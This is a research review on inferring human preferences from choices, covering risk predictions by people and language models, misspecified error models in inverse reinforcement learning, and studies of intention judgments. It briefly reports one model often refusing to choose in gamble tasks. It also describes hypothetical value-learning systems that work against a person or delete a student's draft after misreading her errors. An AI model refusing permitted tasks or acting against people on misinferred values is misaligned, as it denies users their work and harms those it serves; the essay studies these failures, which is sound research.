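People tend to avoid risk when they are likely to win something and seek it when they are likely to lose something. When the chance of winning or losing is small, both tendencies reverse. In *Affect, Empathy, and Regressive Mispredictions of Others' Preferences Under Risk*, Faro and Rottenstreich (2006) found in four studies that people predict this pattern in others but underestimate its strength. People's predictions are too close to risk neutrality, which means caring only about expected value. Faro and Rottenstreich attribute this partly to an empathy gap, in which people underestimate how strongly others feel about risk.

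Liu, Ullman and McCoy (2019), in *People's perception of others' risk preferences*, found a similar gap for one simple gamble. Their 172 participants compared a certain $100 with an even chance of $200, on a scale from 1 (the $100 is much better) to 5 (the gamble is much better). Their own ratings averaged 2.56, but they predicted that the average participant would give 2.96, almost exactly the indifference point of 3. Their predictions were therefore too high for the group as a whole.

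The same participants also learned that other people were indifferent between a certain $100 and an even chance of an unknown prize, and guessed the prize. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing inferences against choosers' own preferences. The average guess was $210, but participants said they themselves would need $267 on average. Both medians were $200, so a minority who strongly disliked risk accounts for much of the difference. Of the participants, 47% expected others to take more risks than they did, 14% expected others to take fewer, and the rest saw no clear difference.

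Not every experiment finds the error. Li, Rohde and Wakker (2017), in *Improving one's choices by putting oneself in others' shoes*, offered 115 students a chance of €15 for correctly predicting another student's choice. When the choice concerned gains, 63% of the students took the safe option and 62% predicted that the other student would. For losses, the figures were 25% and 22%. But the predictions were yes-or-no answers, which don't measure how strongly a student expected someone to avoid risk. Students should have given whichever answer they thought more likely, even if only slightly, so if all of them had known what most people chose, they would all have predicted the safe option for gains.

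An earlier finding suggests that the error is most likely when the other person is abstract. Hsee and Weber (1997) found that people expected others to take more risks than they would themselves, even when accurate predictions earned money, but the difference disappeared when the other person was vivid. The gamblers in GPT-4o's prompts were highly abstract, although nobody has shown that vividness affects a language model in the same way.

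People probably expect others' gambles to be more rational than they are, at least by the standard of expected value. GPT-4o errs in the same direction. Liu, Geng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not collect human predictions for the same gambles, so GPT-4o's error could be larger or smaller than a person's.

### When the assumption helps

An observer can infer people's preferences from their choices only by assuming that the two are connected. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman describe one such assumption, that people choose approximately what is best for them.

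Making the assumption explicit can greatly improve a language model's inferences. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes a diner who walks past an open Chinese restaurant to where he can see the Japanese one, finds it closed, and goes back to the Chinese one. He probably likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. Asked directly, GPT-4o gave this explanation a probability of 1.2%. It gave 48.4% when a program made it estimate how likely each step would be under each of 20 possible explanations and then applied Bayes' rule. Because the diner was invented, the answers were again compared with those of an ideal observer.

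The assumption is also often nearly right. The correlation of 0.48 for real gamblers implies that they mostly took the better gamble, and many everyday choices are easier than those gambles. Jern and colleagues point out that hardly anyone would choose $10 over $20. An observer who expected frequent mistakes in such an easy choice would learn too little from it.

Assuming that people choose rationally is misleading when their departures from rationality are systematic. In Li's experiment, one question gave students €20 and a choice between winning €5 for certain and a 25% chance of winning €20. Another gave them €40 and a choice between losing €15 for certain and a 75% chance of losing €20. Both questions offer the same final amounts, either €25 for certain or a gamble with a 25% chance of €40 and a 75% chance of €20. The students chose the certain option 63% of the time when the question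 was about winning and 25% of the time when it was about losing. An observer who assumes that they care only about the final amount will conclude from the first question that they dislike risk and from the second that they enjoy it. An algorithm that infers rewards from such choices can be wrong in the same way.

### Newer models

Research on the models of 2025 and 2026 has mostly examined how they gamble themselves rather than how they expect people to gamble. Many of them gamble more rationally than earlier models did. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini took a gamble 83% of the time when it was worth more than the certain amount and 54% when it was worth less. For the newer GPT-5.2, the figures were 99% and 3%.

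*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared how 20 models and 360 people chose between gambles. The choices of leading reasoning models correlated with expected value at 0.86 to 1, while those of their conversational counterparts correlated at below 0.5. Versions of the same open model that differed in mathematical training fell into different groups, so that training is a likely cause of the difference. The correlation for people was only 0.14, but the experiment used variations on just three pairs of gambles, and Ge and colleagues think the pairs they chose bring out people's departures from expected value.

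In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured the certain payment that a model considers as good as an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. This payment rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, a level they count as risk-neutral. Two Anthropic models were exceptions to this trend. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than other recent models, and Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose.

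These results give some reason to expect that newer models also overestimate people's rationality. In Liu and Geng's experiments, GPT-4o chose almost as rationally when it played a participant (0.90) as when it predicted one (0.94). But a model can maximise expected value itself and still accurately predict that people don't, so only repeating the prediction task with newer models would show whether they make this error.

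Models do not always err towards rationality when they predict or imitate people. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) gave GPT-4o and the early reasoning model o1-mini the age, gender, education and income of real participants, and asked the models to predict those participants' choices in a series of lotteries. Both models predicted more caution than the participants showed, though o1-mini came closer. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) notes that language models are closer than people to the game-theoretic solution in some guessing games, but also share money more fairly and cooperate more often than people do.

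*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that models playing participants in business experiments were more rational on average than people. In one sales-forecasting experiment, the models reacted less to recent sales than people did. This made their forecasts better when demand was stable, because people overreact to random changes. When demand was actually changing, people already reacted slightly too little, so the models did worse.

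### Training on human choices

Training a model on people's choices makes a much bigger difference. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, on 13,102 problems from the collection of gambles that Liu and Geng had used. On 1,462 new problems, its mean squared error in predicting the share of people who chose each option was about 0.015, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o with reasoning. Its typical error was therefore about 12 percentage points, while GPT-4o's was about 40.

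Part of that gap arises because GPT-4o named one option for each problem, which amounts to predicting that everyone will take it. If 71% of people take a gamble, that prediction has a squared error of 0.08 even though it is right about the majority. Still, Liu and colleagues found much the same bias towards expected value when they asked for percentages instead.

Zhu and colleagues trained one version of their model to reason before it answered, rewarding it for predictions close to the real percentages. It still calculated expected values, but referred more often to psychological factors and biases. Its predictions were as good as those of the versions that answered immediately, so step-by-step reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model overestimate how rational people are. When they replaced the human choices with those of an expected-value maximiser, the model's reasoning changed to match.

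Training a model on a wide range of human choices may not transfer to new kinds of decision. Centaur is a language model trained on data from many psychology experiments. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared Centaur, GPT-5 and three other models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game in which players chose which potion to attempt. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either kept repeating one potion they had mastered or performed surprisingly badly, and Centaur did not match people either.

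A model like Zhu's could replace the Boltzmann rule for inferring what gamblers value, since it predicts their choices far better than expected value does. It would first need a way to represent what each person wants, because it currently predicts what share of a group will take a gamble, and people in the same group can have quite different attitudes to money.

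## Rewards inferred with a wrong model of human error

The Boltzmann rule models every mistake as random, but many real mistakes follow a pattern. A person who never looks more than a few steps ahead will miss the same distant reward every time, and an algorithm that uses the rule will count this as evidence that she doesn't want it.

### A short-sighted walker

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a person crossing a small icy grid with two rewards and some holes. She plans at most four steps ahead and only one reward is that close, so she walks to it without considering the other. A Boltzmann-rational walker would probably take this path only if the nearer reward was not worth much less than the farther one. An algorithm that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational will therefore infer that she doesn't value the farther reward much more, even if she does.

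A simplified version shows how large the error can be. Suppose each reward is worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 to her, with all 25 combinations equally likely, and ignore distance and the risk of slipping. The short-sighted walker goes to the nearer reward whenever it is worth anything. A Boltzmann observer with β = 1 thinks she compared the two. Observers with different assumptions would reach these conclusions:

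| Observer | Chance that the farther reward is worth more | Typical probability given to the true combination |
|---|---|---|
| Has seen nothing | 40% | 4% |
| Knows she is short-sighted, after any number of walks | 30% | 5% |
| Assumes Boltzmann choice, after one walk | 12% | 3.6% |
| Assumes Boltzmann choice, after ten walks | 0.0003% | 0.01% |

The last column is a geometric mean over the 20 combinations for which she would walk to the nearer reward. An observer who knows she is short-sighted learns only that the nearer reward isn't worthless. The Boltzmann observer does worse after one walk than if he had never watched her, and he becomes more certain of the wrong answer with every walk.

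Chan and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. They simulated people with eight kinds of departure from perfect planning, including short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and an exaggerated sense of control over chance events. In 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with 64 possible reward functions, they compared an algorithm that knew the correct kind of error with one that always assumed Boltzmann choice. The wrong assumption reduced accuracy far more than any difference between the kinds of error, and could leave the algorithm with a worse estimate than its prior.

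Even an inexact model of human error could improve the algorithm's inferences. In many cases, an algorithm given the kind of error but not its strength inferred rewards much better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. Confusing two forms of short-sightedness (ignoring everything beyond a fixed number of steps, and steadily giving later rewards less weight) also did less harm than leaving short-sightedness out of the model.

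Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody can directly observe a real person's reward function. An experimenter could ask volunteers what they want, but would then have to make assumptions about the errors in their answers.

### When mistakes are informative

A person's mistakes can reveal what she wants if the observer understands them. Suppose the farther reward on the icy grid is worth 4, and the observer wants to know whether the nearer one is worth 0 or 1. A perfectly rational walker heads for the farther reward in either case, so he can't learn the nearer one's value by watching her. The short-sighted walker goes to the nearer reward if it is worth 1, so her choice shows him which value is correct.

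Contrary to their expectations, Chan and colleagues found that an algorithm with a correct model of a person's errors can learn more from that person than from a perfectly rational one. Every kind of error except loss aversion had at least one strength at which this happened. They also simulated a driver merging into traffic who had one of four possible reward functions. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged in much the same way whatever she wanted, so the algorithm learned almost nothing (0.004 units of information, compared with 0.69 from a yes-or-no answer). When she planned only three steps ahead, her driving depended more on what she wanted, and the algorithm gained 0.70 units on average. For example, if she cared a great deal about speed, she went off the road to overtake the car in front.

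People's errors can reveal more about their preferences than perfectly rational choices would. How often someone picks the worse of two options shows how strongly she prefers the better one, whereas if she never slipped, an observer would learn only which one she prefers. Chan and colleagues suggest teaching people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, but this would help only if the robot had an accurate model of their short-sightedness.

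### The same behaviour with opposite rewards

Instead of assuming an error model in advance, an algorithm might learn it from the person's behaviour, along with her rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that both can't be inferred from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function R combined with a planner p, which turns her rewards into behaviour and includes all her biases. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). They assume he already knows exactly what she would do in every situation, so watching her further would teach him nothing.

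Many combinations still fit. For the short-sighted walker, they include:

| How she plans | What she wants |
|---|---|
| Seeks the highest reward within four steps | Both rewards, especially the farther one |
| Seeks the lowest reward within four steps | To avoid both rewards, especially the farther one |
| Takes whichever step pays most immediately | To take exactly the steps she takes |
| Takes whichever step pays least immediately | To avoid exactly the steps she takes |
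| Behaves this way whatever she wants | Nothing |

The second row reverses both parts of the first, and the two reversals cancel. The Boltzmann rule has the same symmetry, because exp(β · r) equals exp((−β) · (−r)). A chooser with a negative β who hates salad orders it exactly as often as one with a positive β who loves it. IRL algorithms avoid the problem by assuming that β is positive, which no amount of observed behaviour could establish.

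Choosing the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well does not reliably identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. One short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns any explanation into the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Instructions that are just as short can build the explanations in the last three rows from the behaviour, so those explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. The reversed explanation in the second row is only two minus signs longer than the one in the first.

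Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation of a real person is probably longer than these. It would have to state how strong each of her biases is, including why an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate more than what she will pay for wine. They don't prove this. They concede that simplicity depends on the programming language, and that someone could design a language in which the true explanation was the shortest, though the designer would first need to know the true explanation.

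This ambiguity is much more dangerous than the familiar one, in which adding a constant to every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. A robot that adopted the reversed reward function would work against the walker as effectively as it could. Asking her what she wants doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because her answer is also behaviour, and someone who seeks the lowest reward would presumably answer misleadingly.

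People still judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, such as that others are roughly competent and tend to want certain things. Value inference is therefore still possible under their result, but a designer has to build some such assumption into the algorithm, because more data can't replace it.

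### Learning the errors from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well an algorithm could learn human biases from a few weak assumptions. They were wary of having an algorithm assume one particular bias. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. He probably underestimated the work. An algorithm that attributed the missed deadline to impatience might infer that he enjoys writing through the night, and delete his draft so that he can do it again.

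Both versions of the algorithm assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That doesn't rule out someone who always seeks the lowest reward, so each version added a second assumption. One was given what the person wanted in some tasks, and the other assumed that she was close to rational.

In both versions, the planner was a neural network that predicted how the person would move, given a map and a set of rewards. The version with known rewards trained this network on 7,000 maps, then inferred the rewards on 1,000 others by adjusting them until the network reproduced the person's movements. The version without known rewards first trained the network to imitate a perfectly rational walker, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

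Shah and colleagues tested both versions on 12 simulated people. They measured how much reward a perfect planner would earn for the person if it relied on the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the most it could have earned:

| Person | Assumed rational | Assumed Boltzmann | Errors learned, some rewards known | Errors learned, no rewards known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
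| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Rational with random slips | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Short-sighted with random slips | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 |
| Overconfident with random slips | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

Learning people's errors worked better on average than either fixed assumption. But the assumption that people are rational worked well for those who were biased without being erratic, apparently because most of them still ended up at the best location, and a planner only needed to identify that location.

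The neural network also lowered scores because it planned imperfectly. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner that assumed rationality, the score for the rational person rose to 98.1%. They conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the errors. But the two seem closer in size in their averages, where learning gained 7 to 10 points over assuming Boltzmann choice and the network lost about 10 on the rational person.

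One of their checks illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. When the algorithm had no known rewards and did not start from a rational walker, its score fell to 2.6%, but it predicted 72% of the rational person's moves on new maps, compared with 64% when it started from the rational walker. The exact planner, whose inferred rewards were nearly perfect, predicted only 26%. A low figure is not necessarily a bad sign, because several moves are often equally good. But a designer who chose between these algorithms by their predictions would have picked the one whose rewards were useless.

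### How wrong the model can be

Every model of human error will be somewhat wrong, so designers need to know which mistakes in the model matter. Skalse and Abate (2022) answer this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for an algorithm with unlimited data. A person's behaviour depends on her true reward function, and the algorithm finds the reward function that would produce the same behaviour if its model of her were correct. They count a mistake in the model as harmless if the same behaviour is best under both reward functions.

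By this standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates a lot of error, as long as the person takes each available action at least some of the time and the best one most often. The exact frequencies don't matter. A model that assumes perfect choice tolerates no mistakes, which fits how badly it did in Shah's experiment when people made random slips. The Boltzmann model's guarantee doesn't cover the short-sighted walker, because the step she takes most often isn't the best one.

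Skalse and Abate also consider a stricter standard, under which the two reward functions must rank every possible way of behaving in the same order. If inference uses the Boltzmann model, a wrong value of β is the only error that doesn't violate this standard. The stricter standard matters when a robot can't carry out the best plan and has to choose among worse ones.

None of the usual models is robust to a wrong discount rate, the factor γ by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. Suppose a person chooses a reward one step away over another five steps away. The farther reward can be worth at most 1.04 times as much to her as the nearer one if γ is 0.99, but up to 16 times as much if γ is 0.5. An algorithm that assumes 0.99 when the true value is 0.5 can therefore rank the two rewards in the wrong order. This result surprised Skalse and Abate, since designers tend to set γ rather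 arbitrarily. They found the same sensitivity to wrong assumptions about what each action leads to.

These guarantees are all-or-nothing, but Skalse and Abate expect that a slightly wrong γ usually leads to a slightly wrong reward function. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied small errors directly in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* and found one alarming result and one reassuring one.

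The alarming result applies when actions can vary continuously, as with the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of observations, Hong and colleagues can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward function is very far from the inferred one. Under her true rewards, she is enormously more likely than the model predicts to choose the exact angles that the algorithm recorded, but these spikes in probability are so narrow that they hardly change her overall behaviour. A real person is unlikely to have spikes at exactly the angles that someone happened to measure.

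The reassuring result excludes such people by requiring choices to respond smoothly to rewards. Roughly, if making chocolate more rewarding has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, making it more rewarding still can't bring her back to vanilla. Write θ for the numbers that define the true reward function and θ̂ for the algorithm's estimates. Then:

average of ‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2 / c) · D

Here D is the average divergence between the person's choices and the model's predictions, where divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant c is larger when choices depend more sharply on rewards. Halving D halves the limit on the squared error in the inferred rewards. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some simple navigation problems violate the smoothness condition.

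For short-sightedness, the guarantee is only that D is at most 2 · |A| · R / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)) times the difference between the two discount rates, where |A| is the number of actions and R is the largest reward. With five actions, rewards of up to 1 and discount rates of 0.99 and 0.9, that limit is 900, which is too large to be useful in practice. The formula shows that better models reduce the worst case, but not that any particular model is good enough.

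Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging. In one, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and an algorithm had to infer the pad's position from their flying. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers gradually changed the algorithm's model of the player from a skilled pilot to an imitation of these players, and its estimate of the pad's position improved steadily. But the reward function had only one unknown number, the pad's position, and the final model matched the players' behaviour perfectly by design. Inferring what someone wants from a career or a doctor is a much larger problem, and nobody has a perfect imitation of the person to work towards.

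### Whether comparisons express reward or regret

Algorithms that learn from comparisons also need a theory of how people choose. The usual theory is that people comparing short clips of behaviour, such as two attempts by a robot to walk across a room, tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people instead prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one in which the robot gives up less reward compared with the best it could have done from where it was.

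Suppose a robot is five steps from home and loses 1 unit of reward with every step until it arrives. One clip shows it taking two steps towards home, and another shows it taking two steps away. Most people would surely prefer the first clip, but the usual theory predicts an even split because both clips have a total reward of −2.

The regret theory explains this with the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

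V(s) is the most reward the robot can still earn from its position s. Q(s, a) is the most it can earn if it takes action a first. A step towards home has an advantage of 0, because it is the best available. A step away has an advantage of −2, because it uses up one step and adds another to the journey. The clips therefore have total advantages of 0 and −4. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, people prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

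In the study that proposed it, the regret theory described people's actual preferences better than the total-reward theory did. In theory, enough comparisons can also identify the reward function under the regret theory, while under the total-reward theory they may not. For example, adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change the total-reward theory's predictions about clips of equal length. But it can change what the robot should do, since a robot that loses 1 unit per step should hurry home and one that gains 1 unit per step should stay out as long as possible.

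*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies the case where people's comparisons express regret but the algorithm treats them as expressing total reward. The algorithm then learns the advantages and uses them as rewards. In the example, it would learn that a step towards home is worth 0 and a step away is worth −2, when every step is really worth −1.

This mistake does no harm in the original street, because walking straight home still earns the most. When each action has only one possible outcome, the advantage is the true reward plus a correction that Skalse and Abate count among the changes that preserve the ranking of all behaviour. The mistake does harm when the street changes. Suppose a bus stop opens one step behind the robot, and the bus takes it home in one more step. Going back for the bus now loses 2 units instead of 5. But the learned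 rewards subtract 2 units for the step back and nothing for walking forward, so the robot ignores the bus even if they subtract nothing for the bus ride. This happens because the robot has learned which steps were wise in the original street and treats that as what people want.

The dispute matters less for an ordinary chatbot preference model, which compares two complete responses to the same prompt. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the reward of the best possible response. The second term is the same for both, so it cancels, and the two theories make identical predictions. The predictions can differ when annotators judge part of a conversation or a few steps of a longer task, because their preferences may depend on where they expect those steps to lead.

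### Mistaken plans

Better models of human error describe how a mistake comes about. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) models a person who plans only a few steps ahead, carries out that partial plan and then plans again. The person may also carry out an action she didn't intend. The researchers compared the model's inferences with those of people who watched a character try to collect one of three coloured gems in a maze with locked doors.

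In one animation, the character used a key on the first door between it and the red gem, when it should have fetched two more keys first, and got stuck at the second door. As soon as the first door opened, the 18 observers recognised that the character wanted the red gem, although they knew it could no longer get there. A Boltzmann model instead shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one still reachable without a key. The model assumes the character has thought through the whole maze, so it can't easily explain a wasted key as part of an attempt to reach the red gem.

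Across all 16 animations, the limited-planning model's inferences correlated at 0.87 with the observers' average judgments. Models that allowed only for unintended actions did slightly better on animations where the character took a few false steps, but much worse on those with bad plans. So although people tend to expect others' gambles to be more rational than they are, they can recognise a failure to think ahead.

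### Missed patches of ice

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) applies a similar idea to attention. Its simulated driver plans with a picture of the road that includes only some of the objects on it. She tends to include an object if the improvement to her driving would outweigh the effort of keeping the object in mind. She may also have a habit of noticing or overlooking certain things, as someone from southern California might overlook ice.

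In their example, a driver gains 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone and loses 100 for hitting a parked car. A car that drives onto ice slips sideways 40% of the time. A driver with a moderate tendency to overlook ice crosses a harmless patch but avoids one near parked cars, where the danger is great enough to get her attention. A driver with a strong tendency to overlook ice crosses both patches.

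If a driver crosses ice because she overlooks it, an observer who assumes that she sees everything might conclude that she likes ice. Banerjee and colleagues gave a standard IRL algorithm the true rewards, and let it add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the discount rate and the amount of random error. It still couldn't reproduce the behaviour of a driver who overlooked ice. She crossed two patches about equally often, while the driver simulated by the fitted model crossed mainly the first, drove more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A more flexible reward function might have fitted better, but as Shah's experiment showed, a good fit would not have made the inferred rewards correct.

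Attention-aware inverse planning infers drivers' habits of attention from how they drive. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers and recovered their habits of attention to ice and cones well. Habits of attention to parked cars were harder to recover, because overlooking a parked car has such serious consequences that even drivers inclined to do it usually noticed the car. The method also worked in simulations based on ten real traffic scenes, where it needed about 12 minutes of driving per person.

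All the drivers were simulated, and the algorithm was given their rewards. Ordinary IRL does the reverse, assuming a model of how people err and inferring what they want. Banerjee and colleagues leave the harder problem of inferring both errors and rewards to future work.

### Estimating preferences and errors together

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, try to infer preferences and decision-making errors together, though they study language models instead of people. Three open models played games in which a player's earnings could conflict with a partner's earnings or with an environmental outcome. In one game, both players drew on a shared stock that could collapse.

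Abels and colleagues' formula for a choice has one set of numbers for what the player values (money for itself, money for the partner, equality and the environment) and another for how it errs. A simplified version, which leaves out a tendency to repeat the previous action, is:

P(a) = (1 − ε) · [(1 − ω) · P_long(a) + ω · P_short(a)] + ε / |A|

P_long is the Boltzmann choice probability for a player who considers all the remaining rounds, and P_short is the probability for one who considers only the current round. The player is short-sighted with probability ω and picks at random from the |A| available actions with probability ε. A player who contributes little to a common fund may not care about their partner, or may not have thought about later rounds. The algorithm assigns a probability to every combination of values and errors, so its estimate of the player's values reflects this uncertainty.

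The algorithm also relies on assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann consider unavoidable. It doesn't allow β to be negative, and its prior assigns a higher probability to far-sighted and consistent players than to others.

Estimating values and errors together predicted new choices better than assuming perfect planning did. Abels and colleagues had instructed the language models to adopt particular priorities, so they could also compare the inferred values with the intended ones. These correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 across the three games. But when the researchers told the models to care only about the environment, the average inferred weight on the environment was 0.985 in one game, 0.879 in another and 0.423 in the game with the shared stock.

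That low figure could mean that the language models did not follow the instruction in that game. The inference could also have failed, because taking less from the stock can both protect the environment and increase a player's own earnings. An instruction is a better benchmark than anything available for most people, but it records the goal a model was given, which may not be the goal that guided its choices.

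Without any such instructions, the language models appeared to value their partner's earnings about as much as their own in standard one-off choices, but hardly at all in the games. Parameters fitted to the one-off choices consistently underestimated how much the models would earn for themselves in the final round. There was nothing left to plan for in that round, so short-sightedness can't explain the gap. The models may have valued different things in the two settings, or they may have made errors that the formula doesn't include.

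## Ignorance and accident taken as intention

A person can plan well and still do something she didn't want to do, because her hand slips or she doesn't know an important fact. An observer who misses the slip will think she chose the action. If he instead forgets that she didn't know the fact, he will infer a preference she doesn't have. Psychologists have found signs of both errors, but later studies suggest that both are smaller or less certain than they first seemed.

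### Accidents judged in a hurry

*It's no accident* (Rosset, 2008) proposed that people see every action as deliberate by default and need extra thought to see it as an accident. Participants read sentences such as "She broke the vase" and decided whether the action was deliberate or accidental. Some had 2.4 seconds per sentence and others had 5. *Judging the intentionality of ambiguous action* (Eisenkoeck, 2019) reports that the rushed participants judged 22% of the usually accidental actions to be deliberate, compared with 15% for the others.

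One sentence isn't enough to tell whether a woman broke her vase on purpose, so Rosset used the answers of people with more time as the benchmark. Both groups read the same sentences, so where their answers differed, at least one group was wrong, as with Gilbert's distracted listeners.

Rushed people also guess more, however, and guessing pushes every percentage towards 50. When Eisenkoeck repeated the experiment online with 294 people, all four kinds of sentence moved that way:

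| Kind of action | Judged deliberate, 5 seconds | Judged deliberate, 2.4 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly accidental (sneezing from allergies) | 5% | 12% |
| Usually accidental (breaking a vase) | 27% | 32% |
| Usually deliberate (ripping a piece of paper) | 73% | 68% |
| Clearly deliberate (baking a cake) | 96% | 91% |

Participants with no bias towards seeing intention would produce roughly this pattern if hurry made them guess at random on between a tenth and a quarter of the sentences. Eisenkoeck also repeated the analysis without participants who had misjudged more than one of the clear cases. The groups still differed on usually accidental actions (28% against 23%) but no longer on usually deliberate ones (74% in both), which is hard to explain by guessing. But this exclusion removed 41% of the rushed participants and only 21% of the others, so the remaining groups may have differed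 in more than the time they had.

Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012), in *Intentional inferences are not more likely than unintentional ones*, found no effect of time pressure on judgments of ambiguous actions. Their participants also responded faster and more consistently to unintentional actions, which would be surprising if recognizing an accident took extra thought. Eisenkoeck notes that their sample was smaller, and that an effect appeared when they pooled the usually accidental and usually deliberate sentences.

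Rosset also found that people who described the ambiguous events in their own words mostly described deliberate acts, even for the vase. The descriptions may reflect a habit of language. English speakers often mark an accident with a phrase such as "by mistake", so a sentence without one is some evidence that the act was deliberate. In addition, people who sorted 12 sentences into intentional and unintentional later remembered more of the unintentional ones than people who sorted them by pleasantness did. Rosset took this as a sign of deeper processing.

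Moore and Pope avoided language by filming a person's finger strapped to a key. They told participants that the person might press the key or a hidden mechanism might pull the finger down. The mechanism always pulled it, and all 24 trials showed the same movement. *Investigating the effect of cognitive load on the intentionality bias* (Eisenkoeck, de Fockert and Moore, 2024) used this method in two experiments. The 42 people in the first called the movement deliberate 62.5% of the time, and the 323 people in the second did so 61.1% of the time.

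The benchmark there was 50%, which is hard to defend because nobody told the participants that half of the movements were deliberate. Outside a laboratory, almost every key press is deliberate. An observer who assumed this, and saw nothing in the film to suggest otherwise, would be justified in answering "deliberate" more than half the time. The participants' mistakes about the finger therefore don't show that their reasoning was biased.

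The same two experiments tested Rosset's explanation more directly. If seeing an accident takes effort, people who are busy memorising digits should see fewer accidents. In the larger experiment, participants called the movement deliberate 59% of the time with nothing to memorise, 61% with one digit and 63% with six, differences that chance could easily produce. The smaller experiment showed no trend. Eisenkoeck and colleagues suggest that memorising digits may be the wrong distraction for a social judgment. But the idea that people judge automatically and then make an effort to correct themselves has less support here than it had in Gilbert's experiments.

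How an observer describes an action also affects whether it seems intentional. In five studies reported in *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action*, Monroe, Reeder and James (2015) found that people saw concrete, low-level behaviours as intentional whatever they had learned about the person's state of mind. This can be reasonable, since someone who clicks on a fraudulent link moves her finger on purpose even though she doesn't intend to give away her password. In earlier work that Eisenkoeck describes, Malle and Knobe found that people hardly ever call an action intentional if the person had no relevant beliefs about what she was doing. So to judge what someone meant to do, an observer needs to know what she knew when she acted.

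### A violin in the wrong box

Birch and Bloom (2007), in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*, tested whether adults' own knowledge affects their predictions of what a less informed person will do. In their story, Vicki puts her violin in a blue box and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin to another box and rearranges the boxes. Participants then estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each of the four boxes. Those who knew that the violin was now in the red box, which stood where the blue one had been, gave the red box a 34% chance. Those who knew only that the sister had moved the violin gave it 23%.

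The second group is a better benchmark than any in the accident studies. Vicki doesn't know where the violin went, so its real location can't affect where she looks, and an unbiased observer would give the same estimate whether or not he knew that location. The experimenters therefore didn't have to assume anything about how people search for violins. The bias also seemed to require a plausible reason for Vicki to look in the right box. When the violin was in a purple box that stood somewhere new, knowing this did not significantly change participants' estimates.

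The effect is probably real but much smaller than it first seemed. In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) ran the experiment seven times with 3,074 people. They estimated the effect at 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in Birch and Bloom's original study. In their largest experiment, participants put the chance that Vicki would look in the red box at 22% if they knew the violin was there and 17% if they didn't. Across all seven experiments, knowing the violin's location did not significantly lower the chance they gave to the blue box, where Vicki should look. A new study would need 394 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect this small, and Birch and Bloom had about 50.

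One of the seven experiments also casts doubt on what the red-box estimates measure. Participants who knew only that the sister had moved the violin gave the red box 22%. The figure was higher among those who knew the violin was in the purple box (31%) and those whose story didn't mention the sister touching it (29%). Private knowledge that the violin was in the red box can't have caused either increase.

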